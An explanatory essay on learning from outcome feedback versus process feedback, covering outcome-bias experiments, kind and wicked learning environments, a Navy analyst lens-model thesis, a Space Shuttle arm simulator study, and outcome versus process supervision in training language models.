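# Learning from the decision process and from the outcome, in people and in machine learning systems

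## Decisions, reasons and results

People and machine learning systems both improve their decisions through two main kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback is information about how a decision turned out, such as whether it was right or led to a win. Process feedback is information about the steps or reasoning that led to the decision, whatever its result. A chess coach gives outcome feedback by reporting the score of a game, and process feedback by going back through the moves and asking what the player had in mind.

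Good reasoning tends to produce good results, so judging a decision by its reasoning and judging it by its result usually lead to the same verdict. The verdicts can differ, though, and decision analysts have long treated the distinction between a good decision and a good outcome as elementary. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the psychologist Ward Edwards: "A decision is therefore a bet". On that view, whether the bet was good depends on the stakes and the odds at the time, not on how it turned out. Psychologists, accident investigators and AI developers have each had to work out what a learner picks up from feedback on the decision process and from feedback on the outcome, and which mistakes each kind leaves uncorrected.

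### Four parts of a decision

A driver's car will not start on a cold morning, and the driver thinks the battery is dead. This is the interpretation, which is what the decision maker believes the situation to be. The reasoning is that a five-year-old battery is not worth recharging, so it makes sense to replace it. The action is to buy and fit a new battery, and the outcome is that the car starts.

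Suppose that the old battery was fine and the real fault was a corroded clamp on its cable. To fit the new battery, the driver had to remove the clamp, scrape it and tighten it again, which restored the current. The action worked even though the interpretation was false. The driver learns from the outcome only that a new battery fixes a dead car, and will buy another the next time the clamp works loose. A mechanic who asked how the driver knew the battery was at fault, and then tested the old one with a meter, would have found the mistake in a minute.

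Things can go wrong at the other points too. A driver may spot the bad clamp but wrongly conclude that it will last the winter. Another may get everything right and still have the starter motor fail that afternoon. Interpretation is listed separately because careful reasoning cannot make up for a false interpretation. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, a review of research on accidents, point out that people who misread a situation fail to take the right actions and also take wrong ones that would suit the situation they perceive.

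### Sound and faulty reasoning, good and bad results

If we group interpretation and reasoning as "process" and judge both process and result as good or bad, there are four combinations. Mark Otto gives them poker-style names in *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), an Amstat News column for statisticians. A good decision is a deserved win if it turns out well and a bad beat if it turns out badly. A bad decision that turns out badly gets its just deserts, and one that turns out well is dumb luck. The teaching guide *Decision Chain* gives an example of this last case, a driver who goes a year without car insurance and has neither an accident nor a fine.

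Otto thinks dumb luck does the most damage, because people are rewarded before anyone notices the flaw in their decision. It can also be hard to recognise, as in one of his examples from the management of duck hunting in the United States. A model prescribed a generous hunting season in a dry year with few ducks, and the technical team followed it despite having doubts. The team later learned that none of the regulators had used the full season they were allowed. Otto considers the result good but cannot say whether the decision was sound, because the result may have depended on the regulators' restraint.

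Dumb luck can be common even when one rule is clearly better than another. If half of 100 decisions follow a sound rule that is right 80% of the time, and half follow a faulty rule that is right 60% of the time, the faulty rule will still be right in 30 of its 50 decisions on average.

| | Right result | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Sound rule (50 decisions) | 40 | 10 |
| Faulty rule (50 decisions) | 30 | 20 |

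The faulty rule produces 30 of the 70 right results, or about 43%. Someone who praises every right result therefore praises the faulty rule nearly as often as the sound one. Criticising every wrong result is a little more accurate, but a third of the criticism still goes to people who reasoned well.

A supervisor who sees only a person's results can tell which of the two rules that person uses, given enough results. Suppose the supervisor accepts a 5% risk of crediting a user of the faulty rule with the sound one, and wants an 80% chance of recognising a user of the sound rule (a one-sided 5% test with 80% power). That takes roughly 33 decisions. If the supervisor requires at least 25 of the 33 to be right, a user of the faulty rule passes about 4% of the time and a user of the sound rule about 80% of the time. A manager who hires one person a month would need nearly three years to make that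 many decisions. The figure of 33 also assumes that the rules stay fixed and that every result is clear and independent of the rest. By contrast, someone who knows which rule is sound and judges fairly could identify the rule from the reasoning behind a single decision.

### Outcome bias

There is evidence that people judge the quality of a decision by its result, even when the result was partly luck. This habit is called outcome bias. To test for it, Baron and Hershey told people everything the decision maker had known, plus the result, and asked them to rate the decision. The result added nothing relevant to the quality of the decision, so any effect it had on the ratings was bias.

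In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the result was good. Each student saw both versions of each case, spaced well apart, but many remembered their first rating and repeated it, so the design may well understate the effect. When the experimenters asked the last eight students whether results should count, seven said no, but their ratings still showed the effect.

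The students might have imagined a physician who knew more than the questionnaire told them. The third experiment therefore used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, with ratings from −30 to 30. A man who gave up a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300 scored 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Raters also gave lower scores for turning down a gamble that would have won. Taking the sure $200 scored 9.3 in that case and 15.1 if the gamble would have lost.

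Two other experiments examined what causes the bias and which other judgments it affects. People seem to pay more attention to arguments that the outcome supports, so a death during surgery makes the risk of death seem more important. Baron and Hershey found this effect for physicians' decisions to operate but not for patients' decisions or decisions about tests, so it explains at most part of the bias. The bias also affected predictions of the physician's future competence, even though participants were told that someone else performed the operations.

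The fifth experiment tested whether people would trust a lucky decision maker over one who had reasoned better. Its 111 participants, all students in a class on decision making, imagined another student drawing cards for both of them, with each winning $20 for a red card. One deck was half red and half black, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown mix. In one version, the student drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching is a mistake after a red card, which is evidence that the mystery deck holds plenty of reds, but it is sensible after a black card. Participants then said whether they would let this student choose for them again. Among those who changed their minds, 13 of 14 became more willing after two wins, when the switch had been a mistake, and 12 of 15 became less willing after two losses, when it had been sensible.

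The famous 1988 finding came from only twenty students. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online and preregistered hypotheses. This time each person read only one version. On the original seven-point scale, the decision scored 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did. Both gaps were larger than in 1988, although the different design makes the sizes hard to compare. The replication covered one scenario and had no group that rated the decision without hearing a result, so it cannot show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

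Participants in the replication also held different beliefs from the students questioned in 1988. Most of those students thought results should not count, but only 44 people in the replication did. The average answer there was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant that results should definitely count. Those 44 people still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

Professional training does not remove the effect. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, describe a 1991 study by Caplan, Posner and Cheney in which anaesthesiologists rated the same care as substandard when the patient fared badly and as acceptable when the patient did not. Hindsight bias, a related error, often makes this worse, because people who know how things ended overestimate how likely that ending was and how much anyone could have foreseen.

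One remedy is to hide the result from the reviewer. Otto describes a group of leading poker players, including Annie Duke, who reviewed difficult hands together in great detail. Their rule was to describe the situation without revealing what the player did or who won.

### Kind and wicked environments

The figure of 33 decisions assumes that results are noisy but unbiased evidence about the rule, and in some settings they are not. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was famous for spotting typhoid fever before anyone else could. He believed he could recognize the disease by the look of the tongue, and he felt each patient's tongue before making his forecast. He was carrying typhoid from patient to patient on his hands, which made his forecasts come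 true.

He had a perfect record when judged by outcomes, but his interpretation was false. His examination produced the results that confirmed it, so a thousand more patients would only have made him more confident. A colleague could have exposed the error by asking him to diagnose patients by sight, without touching them.

Hogarth calls such an environment wicked because feedback on judgements is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it links each result to the judgement that led to it, which usually means it comes promptly. Hogarth and colleagues make the distinction more exact by comparing the setting where a person learns with the setting where the person applies the lesson. The environment is kind if the two match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. A personnel manager who hires only applicants with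 high test scores never sees how the others would have performed, so the manager can learn little from experience about whether the test works. Another manager gives the chosen recruits the best mentors and then credits the test with their success.

A very noisy environment can still be kind, and predictions in it may be less accurate than in some wicked ones. More experience reduces random error, but it may not correct the systematic mismatch that makes an environment wicked. Hogarth and colleagues regard a kind environment as necessary for accurate intuition, though people can still draw the wrong lesson from good evidence.

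### The loose link, and the case for results

In research on industrial and aviation accidents, Woods and colleagues draw a similar distinction between outcome failures, such as a lost aircraft, and process defects, which are departures from some standard of how to solve the problem. They describe the two as loosely coupled. Engineers build in layers of defence, so a single lapse rarely causes an accident by itself, and people often catch their own mistakes. For example, a pilot who has set the autopilot to the wrong mode may notice an odd reading and recover. Reactor crews at Davis-Besse and later at Three Mile Island misread much the same fault, but only Three Mile Island suffered serious damage.

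Although results are only loosely linked to the quality of a decision, judging the process instead is also difficult. It requires a standard, and Woods and colleagues acknowledge that one is often missing, so a reviewer who corrects a learner's reasoning may be wrong. Formal models of good reasoning tend to come from simpler tasks and may leave out time pressure. Written procedures often depart from what the work demands. Reviewers can ask what other competent practitioners would have done in the same position, which is workable but assumes that their common practice is sound.

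Results do not depend on anyone's theory of good reasoning. A forecaster with a poor record has a problem, however elegant the method. Baron and Hershey, whose experiments made outcome bias famous, accept much of this. When an outsider does not know what the decision maker knew, a bad result is reasonable evidence of a bad decision, especially if the decision maker has a motive to mislead. People can also learn the odds from the results of many similar decisions. In 1992, Hershey and Baron argued that research on judgement by outcomes had failed to establish it as a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, disputed their logic and argued that the habit is worth studying whether or not it is an error.

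Copying winners can also be sensible, since successful people are often more able as well as luckier. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) describes how this policy fails when early luck compounds so much that the very top performers are on average less able than those just below them. One of its examples is an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American singles chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak no higher than 40 to 45 on average, while acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted follow-ups. Results are therefore most trustworthy when there are many of them, luck does not compound, and the learner's own actions do not manufacture them.

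### The same distinction in machine learning

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that developers tune on huge quantities of text. Many current models write out intermediate work, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. The trace is the closest thing a model has to a person's account of their reasons, and like a person's account, it may not match what produced the answer.

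Developers then train models further by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats the method as a framework for sequences of decisions whose consequences are uncertain and may be delayed. The model makes an attempt, and a scoring procedure gives the attempt a numerical reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make whatever earned a high reward more likely, a process that doesn't require the model to want the reward.

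Developers choose what the scoring procedure evaluates. Outcome supervision bases the reward or label on the final answer only, while process supervision assigns rewards or labels to the steps of the reasoning. For example, a model might simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6 in the numerator and the 6 in the denominator. The answer is correct, but the step is invalid, since the same move would wrongly turn 16/62 into 1/2. A checker that compares the answer with a key gives full marks, and the resulting training update makes everything in the trace more likely, including the invalid cancellation. A grader who reads the steps marks the cancellation as invalid. Researchers call a solution with a correct answer and at least one invalid step a flawed positive.

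Models can get far more outcome feedback than people can. A training run can include vastly more than 33 attempts, so a rule that is right 60% of the time is unlikely to be mistaken for one that is right 80% of the time. More attempts don't help, however, if a faulty step happens to give right answers on the training problems and fails only on the problems that users bring later. Hogarth describes this kind of mismatch between learning and target settings. Process supervision can catch such a step, but only if a person or another program can tell valid steps from invalid ones. School mathematics has a clear standard for judging steps, but a medical diagnosis or a business plan often has none that two experts would apply in the same way.

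## Navy analysts shown how they weighed the evidence

Experts may disagree about how to weigh the evidence in a real case, but in a laboratory task the experimenter can decide how much each piece of evidence counts, which gives an exact standard for judging both a person's reasoning and the result. *The Impact of Cognitive Feedback on the Performance of Intelligence Analysts* (Krotow, 1992) used such a task to compare outcome feedback with cognitive feedback, a form of process feedback that shows people how they weighed the evidence and how the evidence relates to the truth.

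Krotow, a US Navy lieutenant, did the study for her master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. Her 24 participants were on active duty and averaged 5.5 years' experience in analysis. She asked them to imagine being on watch at an anti-drugs command in Florida, looking for a vessel that could carry three tons of cocaine from Colombia to the United States. A chart divided part of the Caribbean into 36 numbered squares, each about 60 nautical miles across, and the analysts had to estimate which square the vessel was in.

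For each case, the analysts read three short messages containing four cues: the time since the last contact, the vessel's type and speed, the weather, and the distance of Cuban naval units. In the first case, a lookout had seen the vessel seven hours earlier moving at 18 knots. Winds of up to 45 knots were causing heavy swells, and Cuban units were on exercise within 20 nautical miles. A computer calculated the vessel's "true" position by giving equal weight to speed, weather and time since contact, then adding a random error. The distance of Cuban units had almost no effect on this position, although an analyst might well expect a smuggler to avoid them.

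Krotow randomly assigned 12 analysts to receive only outcome feedback. They could call up the true positions for the cases they had finished, but could not change those answers afterwards. The other 12 could choose from six displays. One showed the weights they had been giving to the cues, another showed the positions they would have chosen by applying those weights consistently, and a third showed the weights the computer used. Two combined these displays, and the last showed the true positions. The instructions advised these analysts to make tentative estimates, consult the displays and revise, repeating this until their weights were close to the computer's.

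### The lens model

Krotow based the displays on the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised to describe judgement under uncertainty. People often cannot observe the thing they want to know, so they view it through a "lens" of imperfect cues, as a doctor judges an infection from a fever and a blood test. The model treats the truth and the person's judgement as two weighted sums of the same cues, each with some error left over:

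truth = (true weight × cue 1) + (true weight × cue 2) + … + error

judgement = (own weight × cue 1) + (own weight × cue 2) + … + error

A standard regression can estimate both sets of weights if there are enough cases. The software estimated the analysts' weights from the positions they chose, so the analysts did not have to describe their reasoning.

Researchers then calculate four correlations, each of which has a maximum of 1:

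- Achievement (rₐ) is the correlation between the person's judgements and the truth.
- Predictability (Rₑ) is the correlation between the truth and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts it. It is low when chance or missing information plays a large part.
- Consistency (Rₛ) is the correlation between the person's judgements and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. It falls when someone treats similar cases differently.
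- Matching (G) is the correlation between the two weighted sums, so it is high when the person's weights lead to much the same predictions as the true ones.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects them:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

C is the correlation between the two errors. It can be above zero if the person has noticed something real that the weighted sums leave out, such as an unlisted cue. If C is zero, achievement is the product of matching, predictability and consistency.

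Suppose predictability is 0.9. One analyst has exactly the right weights but applies them erratically, with a consistency of 0.7. Another applies the wrong weights with perfect consistency and has a matching score of 0.7. Both have an achievement of 0.63, but the first needs to apply the weights more consistently and the second needs different weights. Hammond and Summers made a similar distinction in 1972 between knowing how a task works and having control over that knowledge. According to Holzworth's summary in *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (1999), they argued that poor performance often comes from a lack of control.

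### The results, and how far to trust them

The analysts with cognitive feedback did better on all three measures that Krotow reported.

| | Cognitive and outcome feedback | Outcome feedback only |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | .841 | .658 |
| Matching | .967 | .717 |
| Consistency | .914 | .811 |

The groups differed most in their matching scores, which also varied much more in the outcome group (a standard deviation of .180, against .041). This suggests that some of its members found roughly the right weights and others did not. Someone who gave too much weight to the Cuban Navy could still choose the right square if the mistake was small or another error cancelled it. The true position would then have seemed to confirm the wrong weights. Krotow does not report how often this happened.

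The comparison has serious weaknesses. The cognitive feedback group could also see the true positions, so Krotow was testing cognitive feedback as an addition to outcome feedback, not a replacement. These analysts could also look up the computer's rule and revise their estimates before committing. Anyone who copied the "consistent" positions into the answer column would have automatically raised their consistency score. Krotow did not test the analysts later without the displays, so the scores may show what people can do with an aid rather than what they learned from it. She also does not report which displays they opened.

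The reported statistics are also inconsistent. For achievement, Krotow reports an F value of 4.05 with 1 and 22 degrees of freedom, and a p value of 0.0001. With those degrees of freedom, p would be about 0.06 for achievement, 0.12 for consistency and 0.16 for matching. The sums of squares and mean squares in the same table imply roughly 60 and 100 degrees of freedom, so the F values seem to come from a much larger model than a comparison of two groups. The groups probably did differ, though. If the printed standard deviations describe the 12 people in each group, an ordinary t-test gives a p value below 0.01 for all three measures.

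Even the outcome group's averages don't fit the simple product formula. Given the group's matching and consistency, an achievement of .658 would require a predictability of about 1.13, but a correlation can't exceed 1. The analysts' errors may have been correlated with the computer's, or one of the figures may be wrong. The thesis is interesting for its realistic task and experienced participants, but the case for cognitive feedback has to rest mainly on other experiments.

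### Why correct answers can be poor teachers

Feedback in general is less dependable than people tend to assume. Kluger and DeNisi, in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, combined 607 effect sizes and found that feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the interventions made it worse.

Psychologists had doubted the value of outcome feedback on uncertain tasks since the 1960s. Holzworth describes an experiment by Todd and Hammond (1965) in which 72 students looked at cards showing a circle, a chord across it and a pointer on its edge. The students used the size of the circle and the positions of the chord and pointer to estimate a number on the back. Those who could compare how much they relied on each cue with the cue's true value did better than those who saw the right number after each card. Also seeing the right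 number did not improve their estimates further.

In 1973, Hammond, Summers and Deane gave 30 students the right answer after every trial, information about how the task worked, or both, and found that the right answers impeded performance. Jacoby and colleagues (1984), whom Krotow cites to support her hypothesis, suggested that outcome feedback was dysfunctional in dynamic environments.

One explanation, from the lens model, for how accurate information could do harm is that people respond to random errors by changing a rule that was already good. Suppose an analyst weighs the cues correctly but misses by two squares because of random error. The analyst then gives more weight to the weather, misses in the other direction and changes the weights again. These changes make the analyst less consistent, which lowers achievement. Two experiments from 1976 in Holzworth's bibliography fit this account.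 Schmitt, Coyle and King found that outcome feedback made 160 students significantly less consistent, and Holzworth and Doherty saw consistency rise sharply when they withheld it. Outcome feedback can have this effect even in an environment that is kind in Hogarth's sense, because the outcomes are prompt and accurate but noisy.

People do learn from outcomes when the task is simple enough. In a 1965 experiment, Peterson, Hammond and Summers asked 29 nurses to make 200 predictions from three cues, and told them the right answer each time. The nurses ranked the cues correctly within 20 trials. When the experimenters reversed the cues' order of importance halfway through, the nurses took until the third block of 20 trials to get the new order right.

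In a 1992 medical experiment, showing students the correct answers helped more than showing them the correct weights. Tape, Kripal and Wigton taught 60 medical students to estimate the risk of cardiovascular death from five risk factors, each either present or absent. Students who saw the correct probability for each simulated patient improved markedly on real patient records, while those who saw only the correct weights beside their own did no better than students without feedback. The researchers suggested that weights are more useful when the relationships are complex and people do not know how to combine the cues. However, a correct probability is much more informative than an ordinary outcome, because a real patient with a 10% risk either dies or survives, and neither result reveals that the risk was 10%.

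### Seeing one's own reasoning, or being told the rule

One objection to Krotow's conclusion is that the analysts may have improved because the computer told them the rule, not because they saw their own reasoning. If so, the experiment shows only that people do better on a test when they are told how the answers are calculated.

Testing the objection requires separating the parts of cognitive feedback, as Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor did in a 1989 review. Task information describes how the cues relate to the truth, cognitive information describes how the person uses the cues, and functional validity information describes how the person's judgements relate to the truth. According to Holzworth's summary, they concluded that task information was the part that improved performance.

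Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues then tested the parts directly in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (1992). They had 133 students predict how many games major league baseball teams would win, then repeat the task a week later with one of four combinations of feedback or with none. Students given task information predicted better than those given no feedback. Those shown only their own use of the cues did not, and adding this to task information did not improve predictions further. The students' opinions of the feedback did not differ between groups, so they could not tell which kind was helping. Krotow's analysts had likewise rated both the cognitive displays and the true positions as moderately helpful.

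Balzer, Hammer and colleagues (1994) found the same result in a larger experiment with 323 students, reported in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*. Students again needed task information to improve. Showing the feedback as numbers or graphs made little difference, and neither did making it more elaborate.

Two older experiments had similar results. Nystedt and Magnusson (1973) asked 12 experienced students to judge other students' achievement from five test results. Knowing how well each test predicted achievement made them substantially more accurate, but seeing how much weight they themselves gave each test did not help further. Steinmann (1976) gave two groups statistical information about three tasks, and also gave one group statistics on its own performance. The two groups did equally well, even on the most complex task.

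Karelaia and Hogarth looked for the same pattern across the literature. Their working paper covers 259 task environments from 78 papers, 163 of them with scores from both the beginning and the end of learning. They measured improvement in matching multiplied by consistency, which removes the effect of how predictable the task is. After they adjusted for people's starting level and features of the task, task information was associated with an extra gain of roughly 0.1 on this measure, but with no reliable gain in achievement itself. They found no reliable benefit from outcome feedback or from information about a person's own weights. They call the latter "cognitive feedback", a narrower use of the term than Krotow's. In the journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008; 249 environments from 86 papers), they again concluded that task information was the most effective form of feedback.

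These averages also have limits. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, point out that earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for problems such as measurement error, which may have distorted comparisons between studies. The controlled experiments by Balzer and colleagues are therefore stronger evidence on this question than the regression across studies.

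The objection is largely right, with two qualifications. First, people may need to know the rule before they can use information about themselves. In the experiment by Schmitt, Coyle and King, seeing one's own weights improved achievement and matching only when combined with task information, and only when the task was highly predictable. An analyst who learns that they put 40% of their weight on the Cuban Navy has no reason to change that until they learn that the right figure is close to zero.

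Second, a model that applies a person's own weights can judge better than the person does. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people's judgements had an average correlation of 0.55 with the truth, while linear models of those people reached 0.64. The models' weights reflected the rule no better than the people's did, but the models applied them consistently. Krotow's consistency display showed analysts the output of such a model, so copying it would probably have helped even an analyst with imperfect weights. That gain would come from automation, and the analyst might be no more consistent on the next case.

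Krotow's supervisor, Kishore Sengupta, obtained a result that seems to favour cognitive feedback over simply explaining the task. In *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid (1993) had people manage simulated software projects, where each decision affects the next situation they face. People given cognitive feedback performed best, followed by those given feedforward (guidance about the task in advance). Those given outcome feedback performed poorly. Timing may matter more here than in Steinmann's experiment, since a manager halfway through a late project needs to know its current state. But cognitive feedback usually includes task information, so this ranking does not show that managers benefited from seeing their own reasoning.

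### When knowing the rule does not help

Telling people the rule helps only if they can understand and apply it. In *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, Castellan (1972) had 972 students use a figure's shape (square or triangle) and the direction of its bars (vertical or horizontal) to predict whether an arrow would point left or right. All the students saw the right answer after each of 300 trials. Every 10 or 20 trials, a five-second message also showed the true predictive value of each cue, the student's own reliance on it, both of these, or the percentage of correct answers. None of the messages made the students more accurate.

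The form of the message may explain this failure. A student who learns that shape has a value of 0.6 still does not know whether a square means left or right. In three experiments, Weston, Newell and colleagues (2009) found that extra feedback can help on such tasks if it lets people work out which way each cue points (*The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*).

How well each kind of feedback works also depends on what people already believe about the task. In his 1977 dissertation, Adelman compared outcome and cognitive feedback on tasks whose subject matter suggested the right rule, the wrong rule or no rule at all. When it suggested the right rule, the two kinds of feedback worked equally well. When it suggested no rule, cognitive feedback was better, and Adelman (1981) reports that this was true even on a perfectly predictable task. When it suggested the wrong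 rule, people did equally badly with either kind, unless Adelman took steps to keep them motivated. Krotow's task may have been of this last kind, because experienced analysts had good reason to think that the Cuban Navy mattered. Her participants took the exercise very seriously, which may be why the displays still helped.

### Where the rule comes from

Outside the laboratory, someone first has to discover the rule, as medical researchers have done for some diagnoses. In a trial that Holzworth summarises, Poses and colleagues (1992) taught seven experienced physicians a clinical prediction rule using a lecture, computerised cognitive feedback and regular reports on how common the disease was. Seven others had only the lecture. The trial covered 885 patients, and the physicians with the full programme improved more. The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from the cognitive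 feedback, but it suggests that such training can carry over from simulated cases to real patients.

Krotow hoped that analysts tracking real vessels could see how much each cue mattered in their area. The Navy would have to estimate those weights by regression from records of many earlier cases in which it eventually learned the vessel's position, so this kind of task information is a summary of outcomes. An analyst who sees 200 true positions one at a time has the same evidence, but is liable to react to the random error in each case, while the regression averages those errors out.

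However, a regression can only weigh the cues that someone has thought to record. In two experiments that Klayman published in 1988, 36 students learned to predict the behaviour of a computer display that depended on several cues, some of which he had not pointed out. They used outcome feedback to discover these cues, and did this better when they could design their own experiments.

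## Trainees operating a simulated Space Shuttle arm

Krotow's analysts only had to make an estimate, but people who operate machinery also have to carry out a procedure, and they can break its rules and still get the job done. *The Effects of Outcome and Process Feedback on Performance* (Johnson, 1990) examined feedback on this kind of task, using a NASA simulator for training astronauts on the Space Shuttle's robotic arm.

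The arm released satellites and other payloads into space and brought them back. In the simulator, the trainee had to move the tip of the arm to within a few inches of a floating payload and grapple (latch on to) it. The trainee then had to carry the payload into the shuttle's bay, lower it on to its supports, let go and move the arm away. One hand control moved the tip in three dimensions and the other rotated it. Three windows on a monitor showed views from cameras on the arm and the shuttle. When a grapple succeeded, three lights on the control panel changed from striped to white.

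Trainees also had to follow 27 rules, which included not touching the payload with the tip of the arm, not backing up, and not operating the arm and the cameras at the same time. They could consult the rules whenever they liked. An experimenter recorded every violation but said nothing about it until the attempt was over.

Johnson, a psychologist at the University of Houston, randomly assigned 60 students to two groups and later excluded six, leaving 27 in each. The students made six attempts of up to ten minutes each and received feedback after the first four. The experimenter told both groups that they had made different types of errors, then advised the outcome group to review the rules and gave them the list without saying which rules they had broken. The experimenter read the process group a message about each type of error, which restated the rule and usually suggested how to avoid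 breaking it again. Some suggestions were not much help, such as telling trainees who had backed up, "Don't get yourself in a position where you have to back up."

### Fewer errors, but no more payloads

The groups made almost the same number of errors on the first attempt, before any feedback. From the second attempt to the fifth, the process group made significantly fewer.

| Attempt | Average errors, process | Average errors, outcome | Grapples, process | Grapples, outcome |
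|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.26 | 6.30 | 2 of 27 | 1 of 27 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 6.11 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.92 | 7.26 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 5.15 | 6.30 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 3.07 | 8.44 | 10 | 13 |
| 6 | 5.67 | 9.89 | 9 | 10 |

The process group was no better at seizing the payload, and nobody in either group stowed it. Johnson reports that the outcome group seized it significantly more often on the second attempt, but an exact test, which suits small samples better, gives a p value of about 0.11. On the fifth attempt, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of process feedback runs from about 37 percentage points worse to 15 points better. The experiment was too small to rule out either a useful improvement or a serious decline in performance.

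In the simulator, the number of errors people made was not significantly correlated with whether they grappled the payload. Following the rules could still matter on a real mission, where bumping a satellite might damage it.

Johnson looked separately at the five most common errors, and only backing up differed significantly between the groups. On the fifth attempt, the process group backed up 0.70 times on average and the outcome group 2.55 times, which accounts for about a third of the difference in total errors. Operators also back up to correct an overshoot, so the process group may have approached the payload more accurately, or may have avoided a movement that counted against them. Johnson did not measure how much people moved the arm, so she could not tell whether some of them made fewer errors by moving it less. The process group finished slightly closer to the payload on average,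 which suggests that they were not just keeping the arm still, but this difference was not significant.

### What the two groups were told

Johnson's "outcome" feedback was vague feedback about errors. Both groups could see the outcome that mattered, whether the arm had seized the payload, from the panel lights. The experiment therefore compared specific and vague comments on procedure, and measured their effect mainly by counting the same errors that the specific comments described.

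Specific comments have an obvious advantage, because a trainee who knows only that there were errors has to work out which of 27 rules to think about on the next attempt. *Feedback Design for the Control of a Dynamic Multitasking System* (Neth, Khemlani and Gray, 2008) distinguishes outcome feedback from control feedback, which helps people set short-term goals for what to do next.

However, even the specific comments were about the trainee's actions, not how the trainee had interpreted the situation. Suppose a trainee keeps bumping the payload because one camera makes it look further away than it is. The process message tells the trainee not to touch the payload. An instructor who asked how far away the payload had seemed could have found the cause and suggested another camera. Johnson's experiment included no such conversation, which may be one reason following the rules more closely did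 not lead to more grapples.

### After the feedback stopped

The sixth attempt was meant to show whether people had learned something lasting or only responded to frequent reminders. The process group averaged 5.67 errors on this attempt and the outcome group 9.89, but Johnson found that the difference was not significant.

The reason is that Johnson adjusted the scores for the average number of errors on attempts 2 to 5. The feedback had already affected those errors, so the adjustment removed part of the effect she was testing for. Comparing the raw averages gives a t value of about 2.9 and a p value of about 0.005. Adjusting for the first attempt, as she did in her main analysis, would have been more informative.

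The process group's advantage therefore probably lasted for at least one attempt without new feedback. But its errors rose from 3.07 to 5.67 on that attempt, only slightly fewer than it had made at the start. Most of the final gap arose because the outcome group got worse, from 6.30 errors on the first attempt to 9.89 on the last. Without a group that received no feedback, there is no way to tell whether the vague messages contributed to this decline.

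The exclusions may also have favoured the process group. Three of the six excluded students had failed to follow the task instructions, and all three were in that group. If they would have broken many rules, leaving them out made process feedback look more effective. The sixth attempt repeated the same task only minutes later, so it shows little about how people would handle a different payload or return to the simulator after a month.

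### Confidence and motivation

Johnson thought confidence and motivation might matter more to people who had less information. Before each of the first five attempts, the trainees rated their confidence that they could grapple the payload. On the fifth attempt, more confident trainees tended to make fewer errors in the outcome group but more in the process group. Trainees who reported more interest and enjoyment also tended to make fewer errors in the outcome group, but there was no clear difference in the process group.

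Her explanation is that process feedback shows people what to change, while people without it have to rely on their own drive to find out. This is plausible, since someone in the outcome group had to go back through a long list of rules and guess which ones applied. She suggests that confident people in the process group may have become overconfident, or may have been more active and so had more chances to make mistakes.

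The evidence for all this is weak. None of the relationships within a single group reached the usual 5% threshold, and Johnson relaxed it to 10% because the groups were small. The contrast between the groups was significant at the 5% level for motivation on both attempts she examined, but for confidence only on the fifth attempt. The confidence result is doubtful, because Johnson reports that allowing for the contrast explained an extra 8% of the variation in errors, but the totals in the same table rise only from 24% to 28%, too small an increase to be significant. She also measured motivation only after the last attempt, so people may have enjoyed the task because they had done well at it.

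Process feedback did not make the trainees feel more competent. The two groups rated their own ability about equally, although one had made far fewer errors. Balzer's students, who predicted baseball results, also could not tell which kind of feedback was helping them.

Johnson (1993) ran a follow-up on another simulator of the arm, reported in *The Effects of Instructional Sets on Reactions to and Performance*. She suggested that outcome feedback may encourage people to prove their ability, while feedback on how to improve encourages them to increase it. She tested this idea by changing the task instructions, not the feedback. The experiment had only four participants, and a computer fault destroyed one person's performance data, so it provides little evidence for or against her idea.

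### When trainees can see the result for themselves

Other simulator studies suggest why Johnson's process feedback reduced errors without producing more grapples. *The Impact Of Different Feedback Types On Decision-Making In Simulation Based Training* (Astwood, Van Buskirk and colleagues, 2008) compared process feedback, outcome feedback, normative feedback (how a person's performance compares with other people's) and no feedback. The 48 participants performed best with process feedback.

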